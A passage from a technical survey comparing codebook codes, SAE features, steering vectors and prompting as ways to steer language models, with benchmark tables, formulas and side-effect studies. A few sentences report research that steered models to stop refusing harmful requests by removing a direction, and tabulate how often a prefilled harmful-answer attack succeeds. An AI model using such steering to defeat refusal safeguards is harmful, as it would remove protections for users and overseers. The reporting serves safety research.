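The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives some scored examples. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the request, so it scored 0, where an ordinary average would be 1. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned about drinking too much. That answer got 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5.

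A test that looked only for the concept would count both answers as successes. Tamkin and colleagues used word lists to test their codes in this way. When the codes turned a war into a video game, the passage counted as a success, although it resembles the guide to Beijing more than the warning about alcohol.

Under this formula, an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0, and every other answer scores between 1 (for three ratings of 1) and 2 (for three ratings of 2). An average of 0.2 therefore means that between 10% and 20% of the answers had no ratings of 0.

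The judge is a noisy instrument. Five people each rated 30 of the texts, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves, but that isn't very well. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a feature for ornithology produced a biography of Walt Disney in which he is a small brown bird who grows up among finches. The judge gave it 0 for the concept. (The label was misspelt, which may have been the reason.)

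### The first results

These are the average scores from January 2025:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA finetuning | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
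| SAE feature, added | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Simple trained vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

(LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of finetuning that trains small additions to the model's weight matrices.)

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept in its response. Prompting scored higher than every kind of steering vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeats the prompting test on the larger model and gets 1.079, so at least that score has been reproduced.

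SAE features may score no better than an unsteered model, which sometimes includes the concept by chance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores of 0.16 to 0.17 for three unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts, close to the SAE average of 0.165. The baseline on the original 500 concepts could be lower, since some methods in the table scored well below 0.16 even at their best strength. But when Yang and colleagues reran the methods in October 2026 and subtracted the unsteered score, SAE features gained only 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.08 on the larger one, while the difference in means gained 0.22 and 0.35.

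How well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers towards it. Wu and colleagues also measured how often each direction scored a text with the concept above a text without it. The linear classifier and the difference in means both did so 94% of the time, but the classifier was much worse at steering. A classifier only needs a direction that separates the two sets of texts, and later layers may make little use of that direction. When Wu and colleagues picked the SAE feature that best detected each concept, instead of using Neuronpedia's labels, detection improved from 70% to 92% but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. Tamkin and colleagues likewise chose their topic codes by where they were active. Forcing those codes worked, but the AxBench results suggest that an operator should test each new code before relying on it.

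### Better SAE features

Wu and colleagues suspected that the SAE scores were poor partly because Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single words more than broader ideas. Two later papers support their suspicion.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), gave each feature an output score, which estimates how strongly it affects what the model writes. Keeping only the high-scoring features nearly tripled the SAE result on the larger Gemma model. At layer 31, SAE features then did better than all the other vectors. However, this filtering drops the concepts whose features do badly, while the original test required every method to attempt all 500 concepts.

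Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For every feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens, and tried thresholds from 5% to 95%. They penalized false alarms heavily, so that for a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counted about ten times as much as one miss. They then dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

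They steered the larger Gemma model by clamping these features. For several forums, the average score matched LoRA's original score of about 0.6. This was roughly three times what SAE features scored in the first test, but prompting still did clearly better.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts rather than the new tags. Prompting also improved on the new tags, which suggests that they are easier and that LoRA might have improved too. But easier tags can't explain the whole gain. On the concept rating alone, the selected features did nearly as well as prompting, while features with Neuronpedia's labels were far behind. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels.

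The remaining gap is mostly in fluency and in answering the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "an exercise in controlled damage" and doubt it will match prompting in practical use. They also failed to steer a Llama model well with the same approach.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that features selected for staying active throughout texts on a topic still steered nearly as well when they left out the output score. So such features often do help to produce the topic. This is encouraging for codes, because Tamkin and colleagues applied the same idea with one fixed threshold, keeping codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage. The result seems to conflict with the finding that good detectors can steer badly, but the two tests measured detection differently. Wu and colleagues used each feature's single highest activation in a text, which could favour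 features for individual words.

### SAE features against differences in means

AxBench tests only whether a model works a concept into its answer. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the two kinds of vector on tasks that a program can check. The difference vector came from running the model with and without an instruction or worked examples. The SAE vector was a single feature that became active when these were present. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best SAE feature for each task:

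| Task | No steering | Difference vector | SAE feature | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON, a data format | – | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 |
| Lowercase only | 0 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 |
| Uppercase only | 0 | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K maths, 2B model | 5.8 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| GSM8K maths, 9B model | 22.4 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 |
| SVAMP maths, 9B model | 64.7 | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

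Neither kind of vector was better overall. The difference vector was much better for JSON, and the SAE feature was better for uppercase and most of the maths. They were about equally good at making the model answer in one of ten other languages. The lowercase percentages are consistent with a set of 90 requests, so the gap there would be only three answers.

In the maths tasks, the simple prompt was a single word at the start of the answer, such as "Since" or "First". It did about as well as the better vector each time. The difference vector often made the larger model begin with "First", so these vectors may work partly by supplying a good opening word. Giving the model eight worked examples was far better than either, with the larger model reaching 69.7% on GSM8K.

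Labels were again unreliable for finding features. The feature that produced uppercase text was labeled as being about rules and conditions in user agreements, so an operator searching for "uppercase" wouldn't have found it.

### Newer vectors

AxBench scores have risen a long way since January 2025. Heyman and Vandeputte list results for both models at layer 20:

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
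| *One vector, one layer* | | |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained to predict example texts | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| *More elaborate methods* | | |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| *Prompting* | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The first four rows all use the same operator, which adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state at each token. Only the numbers in the vector differ, and on the larger model this difference nearly triples the score. The second row is very similar in principle to the "simple trained vector" that scored 0.001 and 0.024 at this layer in the first test. Details such as the vector's length and the training settings evidently matter a lot, so a low score may be due more to one poor implementation than to a bad idea.

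To imitate a prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte record the model's hidden states with and without a steering prompt, then train the vector to turn the states without the prompt into the states with it. Preference training, which comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the vector to make the model favour the answer with the concept over the one without it.

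HyperSteer trains a separate network to produce the vector from a description of the concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) extends this approach with a network of 98 million parameters (for the smaller model) that moves the hidden state in three steps. The network can attempt concepts that weren't in its training data, so the operator doesn't have to train a new vector for each one.

A-PSR adds a vector at every layer and lets the strength vary from token to token:

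$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; h \cdot u + b)$$

Training sets the vectors $u$ and $v$ and the number $b$, and the operator still chooses $\alpha$. The layer leaves a token unchanged where $\lambda(h)$ is zero, so steering can imitate the uneven effect of a prompt across tokens.

The January 2025 conclusion that prompting beats all steering from inside the model no longer holds for the AxBench score, because A-PSR now has a narrow lead when it has enough examples. In Yang and colleagues' rerun on the larger model, A-PSR raised the score by 1.18 with all 144 training examples, while prompting raised it by 1.03. In a separate test with 24 examples, A-PSR raised it by 0.91 and prompting by 1.06. A-PSR's advantage comes from expressing the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

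### Why codes have no score

Yang and colleagues didn't test forcing codes, and their wider catalogue of more than 30 methods doesn't include it. The existing codebook models continue children's stories and Wikipedia articles, and nobody has trained them to follow instructions, so most of their answers would probably score 0 for following the request, whichever codes the operator forced. A meaningful test would first require building a codebook version of a model like Gemma 2.

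Of the methods AxBench covers, SAE features are the most similar to codes, since both come from a list that a network learned without labels. The results for SAE features suggest that forced codes would work badly if the operator relied on machine-written labels to choose them, and considerably better after careful selection. Codes might also work better than these results suggest, because the rest of a codebook model learns to use its codes during training, while Gemma was trained without an SAE.

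The choice of concepts would matter too. The original 500 came from the SAEs' labels, so each concept had a feature with that label, though the label may not have been accurate. A codebook might have no code for many of them. Taking the concepts from the codebook's codes would give it the same advantage the SAEs had. The test would also need scores for the codebook model when unsteered and when prompted, because the codebooks may make its answers less fluent even without steering.

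## Which method acts more precisely on its target?

Neither method is clearly more precise. Codes pick out simple patterns in text much better than single neurons do, and forcing them has usually had the expected effect. However, researchers have tried them only on easy concepts. In the most detailed test of steering vectors, about a third of the answers shifted in the opposite direction from the one intended, but many of the behaviours in that test are hard to define.

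Precision can also mean three different things. A code, SAE feature or steering vector for dragons is a good detector if it responds only to text about dragons. It is a good control if turning it on produces dragons and nothing unrelated. It is reliable if it does this after almost every prompt. Detection is the easiest to check because it can be tested on text without steering the model, but a good detector can still be useless for steering.

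### Detecting a word without producing it

Arad and colleagues studied a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that detects the word "primary". They turned it up while the model continued the sentence "She saw a". The model wrote about a teacher at medium strength and mostly repeated "school" at high strength. It was producing what usually comes after "primary", as if that word had just appeared in the text. By contrast, turning up a feature in layer 22 produced the word "hair", in "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", although "hair" was not among the words that activated the feature most.

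They measured this difference with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most, which they found by running the model's final step on the direction as if it were a finished hidden state. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on these tokens. For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without the feature turned up, and the score compares how strongly it predicts the listed token that ranks highest:

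$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If steering makes the token the most likely one, the bracket is almost 1 and the score is roughly the gain in probability. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. In a sample of 100 features from every layer, few scored high on both. Detectors were mostly in the first half of the network, and features with a strong effect on the output were mostly in the last third.

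The same distinction should apply to codes. A state code on TokFSM is active when the model has just read a state, and forcing it makes the model predict what follows that state, as Tamkin and colleagues intended. But their code for months is active on the word "August" in phrases like "in August", so forcing it would probably make the model write a day or a year next rather than a month. Topic codes mostly avoid this problem because text about football tends to stay on football.

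### Codes against search patterns

Tamkin and colleagues used regular expressions, which are search patterns, to measure detection in ordinary text. For example, the pattern `2\d\d\d` matches a 2 followed by any three digits, such as a year beginning with 2. They collected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, wrote a pattern for each, and counted a code's activation as correct if its pattern matched the text at that point.

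They then compared each code with the best single neuron, using the same method as on TokFSM, where the codes averaged 97.1% precision. On ordinary text, the codes were on average over 30% more precise than the best neurons.

The researchers point out two weaknesses. First, the patterns are incomplete, which lowers the scores of both codes and neurons. For example, a code for countries is penalised when it correctly activates on a country missing from the pattern. The second weakness favours the codes, because the researchers wrote patterns only for codes they had already judged interpretable, and not for neurons with equally clear meanings of their own.

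They argue that searching "all 410 million neurons" for the best competitor reduces this bias. But 410 million is the model's parameter count. With 24 layers and about 4,096 neurons in each MLP block, the model has roughly 98,000 neurons. That is still a large search. As on TokFSM, though, nobody has compared the codes with stronger competitors such as SAE features or differences in means.

The test also misses codes that no simple pattern can describe. In the children's story model, a code for fighting can be active on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" beside it. Such a code might track a fight through a story very well but would score poorly in a search for fighting words.

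### Codes in a survival game

The strongest evidence against codes as detectors comes from Eaton and colleagues, who studied the agent IRIS playing the game Crafter. IRIS turns each picture into a combination of codes from a list of 512, and a transformer predicts how the game will continue.

The researchers recorded 714 episodes. For each code in a picture, they used Grad-CAM to find the regions most closely linked to that code. About 90% of the maps were blank, which left 205,231 maps covering 477 codes. They cut out the marked regions, converted them to lists of numbers with an image classifier, and measured how similar each code's cut-outs were to their average. For most codes, the cut-outs were barely more alike than random ones. Only a handful of codes were consistent, including ones for stone, grass and water.

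Eaton and colleagues suggest that the network has no need to give water its own code because of how it is trained. Training rewards the network for rebuilding the whole picture from all the codes together, and the numbers behind each code already depend on the whole picture.

Some of this reasoning applies to text. In a codebook model, attention lets each activation draw on all earlier tokens, several codes are active together, and training doesn't require a code to represent something people can name. This is consistent with what Tamkin and his colleagues found when they couldn't interpret many of the codes in their larger model.

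However, the study's numbers are a poor guide to text. Unlike pixels, words already have meanings, and keeping track of months or topics directly helps a model predict the next word. The method is also designed to find things with a location in the image, so a code for "it is night" might look inconsistent even if it worked perfectly. The researchers also didn't force any codes. Their study is good evidence that making a hidden state discrete is not enough to make it interpretable, but it can't show how often codes in a language model are clear or how well they steer.

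### Labels that name the wrong effect

SAE features have a similar problem with labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered models with the same feature at several strengths instead of one. In a small Qwen model, they picked a feature that was most active in text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each strength:

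| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

(The coefficients are large because the hidden states are long lists with an average length, in the geometric sense, of about 1,600.)

At a coefficient of +500, the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection" instead of producing more disclaimers, as it should have if the label described the feature's effect. Most of these answers were also repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

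A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. Subtracting it reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label would suggest. But it also raised the share written in the first person plural ("we") from 5.6% to 100%, and most of the text remained fluent. An operator who relied on the label would have got part of the expected effect and an unwanted change of voice.

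It isn't clear how common such clean switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 features most closely associated with the Qwen model's philosophical style and found no others. But the text was usually already breaking down by the time steering changed the style, so the screen could have missed some.

These results are relevant to codes because Tamkin and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a single direction can hold several features at different strengths. Suppose $x$ is the strength along a direction, and a later layer computes $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$ and acts on the largest. The first is largest when $x$ is below 1, the second when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and the third when $x$ is above 2. Increasing $x$ would then switch from one feature to another. A code has only one length, so forcing it once can't cause such a switch. This is the best argument that discreteness itself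 improves precision. But it doesn't apply to the all-codes version of topic steering, because forcing eight copies of a code is the same as multiplying it by eight.

### Choosing features by what they do

An operator can test each feature's effect instead of relying on its label. Arad and colleagues generated continuations of up to 20 tokens and counted how many of the feature's listed tokens appeared in each. With no features discarded, the average was 0.5 to 0.6. Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to 1.1 to 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no clear difference.

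This test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens. AxBench avoids this problem because its judge rates the text against a separate description of the concept, but filtering contributed less there than the near-tripling reported earlier. It raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The unfiltered scores, which came from the researchers' own run, were already well above the original benchmark's figures for SAE features.

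In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the link between labels and control more broadly, with 90 SAEs on three models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it, and they scored steering with AxBench's method. The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and disappeared among those with more than 500. This is mildly encouraging for codebooks with a small $k$, although each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

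They then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by 52.5% over selecting by output score, and the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. So once an operator has found features with strong effects, a more interpretable SAE seems to bring no further benefit.

Choosing features only by how closely their activity matches a behaviour also gives suboptimal steering, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). One reason may be that an SAE often splits a concept across several features that point in similar directions. The paper proposes steering with some of these neighbouring features too. Forcing all 18 codes for video games may have a similar benefit, but it makes it unclear which of the codes cause the effect.

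An operator could test codes individually by forcing each one after a neutral prompt and listing the tokens that become more likely. This would take one short run per code and no search for a coefficient. Tamkin and colleagues report forcing topic codes only in groups, so some of those codes may have had no effect.

### Answers that move the wrong way

A vector can work well on average and still fail on many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For example, choosing 10 dollars now over 100 dollars after a week shows a preference for immediate rewards.

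For each set, Braun took 250 questions and recorded the hidden state at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat with each of the two answers filled in. The average difference between the two hidden states became the steering vector, which Braun then added with a coefficient of 1 on 500 new questions. The measure is the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities:

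$$\Delta m = \big[\mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{steered}} - \big[\mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour. Suppose its logit is 2 and the other answer's is 3, so the gap is −1. If steering changes the gap to 0.5, the effect is +1.5 and $y^+$ now has the higher logit. If steering changes the gap to −1.4, the effect is −0.4 and $y^+$ has become less likely.

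On average, the vectors moved the model's answers in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions they moved them the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50%, no better than chance, for others.

Two properties of the training examples helped predict which behaviours could be steered reliably. One is how closely the individual differences point the same way. If two questions give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. The differences (2, 6) and (2, −6) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it. The steering vector is the same for both pairs, but it represents the second much less well. The other property is how clearly the two groups of hidden states separate along the steering vector. Behaviours that did well on either measure had larger effects and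 fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no type of prompt was consistently better. With every type, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of the questions. Braun concludes that some behaviours are too complex for one fixed direction to represent. This seems plausible, though the experiments cover only one layer of one 2023 model and measure a single answer token instead of written text.

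Nobody has published a similar count for forced codes. Tamkin and his colleagues report an average over 500 state swaps and, for topics, the share of passages that contained a listed word. Forcing the dragon codes left 35% of the stories without a dragon, but the codes might still have made one more likely in every case. Researchers could get a figure comparable to Braun's by measuring the change in the probability of "dragon" after each prompt. The result is hard to predict because the change from forcing a code depends on which code it replaces, which might make the change suit each prompt better or make it less consistent.

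### Is discreteness the reason?

Even if codes turned out to be more precise, that might not be because they are either on or off. Forcing a single code doesn't limit the effect to one concept, because later layers receive the sum of the codes as ordinary numbers. If two codes point in similar directions, forcing one also moves the hidden state towards the other.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, examined this overlap in SAE features. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding the first with a coefficient of 10 also moves the hidden state by 4 along the second. The researchers steered models towards refusing requests and found that features with closer neighbours tended to need a smaller push. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.55 in Gemma but only −0.16 to −0.27 in Llama. They suggest that the neighbours added to the effect. They had chosen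 features related to refusal, so many neighbours probably had a similar effect, but when steering towards other behaviours, a neighbour might add something unwanted. Codebook training doesn't explicitly push codes apart, so codes could overlap in the same way.

Another possible reason for the codes' precision is that Tamkin and colleagues retrained the whole network around them. Retraining might make features of varying strength more precise too. The researchers also trained codebooks on frozen models, but they report only the loss of accuracy, not how precise those codes were.

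Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, fitted codebooks to four models without retraining the models. The tasks were classifying film reviews, toxic comments and news articles. For each text, they found the word that most influenced the model's prediction, looked up its code, and removed the code's direction from the representation of the text. They then measured how much worse a small classifier performed on the altered representation. Across 12 combinations of model and task, one of their two kinds of codebook caused the largest drop in seven, simple clusters of hidden states in three, and SAEs in two.

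So discrete units can capture something important in a model that nobody has retrained to use them. But in this method a code stands in for a word's whole hidden state, so removing its direction may remove much more than one concept. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that the direction matters without showing that it is precise. A test with people gives better evidence. They could work out the model's prediction from pictures of the words behind a code 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clusters. But this test measured detection, and the researchers didn't steer any text. To separate the effect of discreteness from that of retraining, somebody would have to retrain the same model around SAE features of varying strength and compare them with discrete codes on the same concepts.

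The choice of concepts may matter even more. Researchers have tested codes on states spelled out in digits, visible features of text and topics with an obvious keyword. Braun's behaviours include a willingness to manipulate people, which a codebook might spread over many codes or not represent at all. With the same method, the share of answers that moved the wrong way varied from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. An advantage measured on concepts such as months and football could easily disappear on harder ones.

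## What else changes when a code or a vector is applied?

Steering vectors usually change much more than the operator intended. In the broadest test so far, pushing a model towards one behaviour measurably changed 22 to 33 others. Nobody has published a comparable test for forced codes. There is a reasonable argument that codes should do less damage, but it applies only to some kinds of side effect, and forcing a code can break the argument's assumptions.

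### Costs with steering off and on

When α is zero, a steering vector has no effect on the model. A codebook model is less accurate and slower, as described earlier, even when no code is forced. Forcing a code may degrade performance further, but only while the operator is steering.

Which method is cheaper therefore depends on how often the operator steers. Suppose codebooks lower some measure of quality by $s$ points all the time, forcing a code lowers it by a further $c_{\text{code}}$, and adding a vector to an ordinary model lowers it by $c_{\text{vec}}$. If the operator steers a share $p$ of all requests, codes have the lower average cost when

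$$s + p\,c_{\text{code}} < p\,c_{\text{vec}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{s}{c_{\text{vec}} - c_{\text{code}}}.$$

The second form assumes that forcing a code does less damage than adding a vector. With made-up values of 4 for $s$, 2 for forcing a code and 10 for adding a vector, codes do less total damage only if the operator steers more than half of all requests. If forcing a code does as much damage as adding a vector, codes never do less total damage. Tamkin and colleagues measured $s$ but not the other two quantities.

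A codebook model may also differ from the original in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, even when no code is forced. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is a new network and might, for example, have different biases.

### What vectors change besides their target

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic researchers took 29 features related to social bias and politics from Claude 3 Sonnet and added each one at strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

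But steering had side effects even within the safe range. Moving a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9%. Some side effects were welcome. Turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias in all nine categories tested. In a small comparison, prompts had similar side effects, so the problem isn't limited to steering a model's internals.

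Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three main models, with 18 sets of questions. They steered each model to reduce hallucination or bias, or to stop refusing harmful requests, and then measured everything else. Their summary of the side effects, which they call entanglement, is

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

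where $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the target. If three such scores change by +2, −2 and +10 points, the entanglement is 6. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out and gives more weight to large changes.

Reasoning changed by less than 2 points. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and judgements about morality and politics changed by more than 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5 in the other two models. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left by as much as 28% and another's to the right by as much as 25%. Stopping a model from refusing had the most widespread side effects. The most effective methods for doing this remove a direction from the hidden state instead of adding a vector, so the results only partly apply to steering vectors as defined here.

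These figures come from settings chosen to limit damage. Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination often had more than twice the entanglement. They also tried steering only when the prompt's hidden state resembled those of the prompts they wanted to affect. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to the filtered level. An operator could force codes selectively in the same way, but the drawback that codes have even when none is forced would remain.

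The finding that steering does little harm to reasoning may depend on the type of test. Siu and colleagues mainly used multiple-choice questions, and Braun cites earlier work in which moderate steering lowered scores on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, by only a couple of points. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, at strengths chosen to limit losses on three multiple-choice tests to at most 3 points. On GSM8K, where a model has to write out its solution, accuracy still fell by an average of 10.2 points. However, Raj used only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction individually showed a clear decline. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by 6.6%. A slight loss of quality at each token could explain the difference between the tests, because it would matter more in a long solution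 than in a one-letter answer.

Steering a model towards refusing has a similar side effect. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that this steering lowered Phi-3 Mini's scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so extra refusals can't explain the drop.

### Side effects in fluent text

The figure of 22 to 33 other behaviours comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues' *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They wrote descriptions of 67 behaviours, such as being concise or admitting uncertainty, and found vectors that reliably produced about 50 of them in each of three models. They steered with each vector at five strengths, on 96 prompts ranging from coding questions to angry complaints. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The researchers fitted a straight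 line to the scores to measure how much each behaviour changed as the strength increased.

Between a third and half of the possible side effects were statistically significant. A typical one changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from what the vectors represent and not just from disturbing the network.

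The count of side effects is higher than the number of separate problems, because one pattern, in which answers become longer and more detailed or shorter and blunter, accounts for about 64% of the variation. For example, a vector that makes answers more detailed tends to raise their scores for depth of explanation and lower their scores for concision, which counts as two side effects. However, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

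Two traits can also have opposite side effects on each other. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The angle between the two vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector is added. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation.

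They used only strengths at which the text had not started to break down. So steering can cause two separate problems. It can damage the text, making it repetitive or incoherent, and it can change other behaviours even when the text stays fluent. The main argument for codes concerns damage to the text.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried to reduce the damage by training. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more cautious about harmful requests, which also made its answers to ordinary questions worse. They attributed this to the vectors producing hidden states that had not occurred during the model's training.

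Their method, KL-then-steer, lets the model practise with vectors switched on. It finetunes the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{v}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is an ordinary request, $P_v$ is the finetuned model's prediction with a random steering vector $v$, and $P$ is the original model's prediction without one. Taken too far, this would teach the model to ignore steering altogether. But because the training used mostly harmless requests, the vectors still had an effect on attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

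The table shows the quality of answers to 80 ordinary questions, scored out of 10 by GPT-4. It also shows how often an attack succeeded when the attacker had already written the start of a harmful answer. (Strengths are without their minus signs.)

| Strength | Original: quality | Original: attacks | Retrained: quality | Retrained: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% | 6.63 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86% | 6.43 | 88% |
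| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74% | 5.17 | 74% |

At the highest strength, steering lowered quality by 1.86 points in the original model and 1.46 in the retrained model, with the same protection against the attack. At a strength of 0.5, the retrained model lost only 0.20 points, but steering barely reduced the attack's success. Retraining therefore helped, though most of the quality loss at the highest strength remained. On this small test, retraining did not lower quality when the model was unsteered.

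Codebook training also trains later layers on codes, but only in the combinations that the network selects. Researchers could adapt Stickland and colleagues' method by forcing random codes during finetuning and penalising changes on unrelated text, but nobody has reported trying this.

### Is a sum of learned codes safer?

The argument for codes is that a codebook's output after a swap is still a sum of $k$ codes, which is what the later layers normally receive, while a steering vector can move the hidden state anywhere.

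Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) formalize this worry in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proving that adding a difference in means almost surely produces a hidden state that no prompt could produce. A model can read only finitely many prompts, because their length is limited, so the hidden states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A steered state would have to land exactly on one of those points. But the theorem doesn't show that steering does damage, because a state a billionth of a unit from a natural one would also be unreachable and almost certainly harmless.

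Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, provide better evidence that unnatural hidden states make steered text worse. They trained a separate network on a Llama model's ordinary hidden states and used it to move steered states back towards natural ones, which gave the text a better balance of fluency and concept strength. This result supports the reasoning behind codes, but it also gives operators a way to reduce the damage without retraining the language model.

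Forced codes meet the argument's conditions best when $k = 1$, because any code that the network sometimes selects is then an output that the later layers received in training. The rest of the hidden state may still not match the forced code. On TokFSM, for example, the digits in the text contradicted the forced state code, which never happened in training.

The all-codes version of topic steering breaks the conditions outright. A codebook with $k = 8$ always selects eight different codes, so eight copies of one code never occur in normal running. They are also unusually large. If all codes have length $L$ and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, the sum of eight different codes has length

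$$L\sqrt{8 + 56c}.$$

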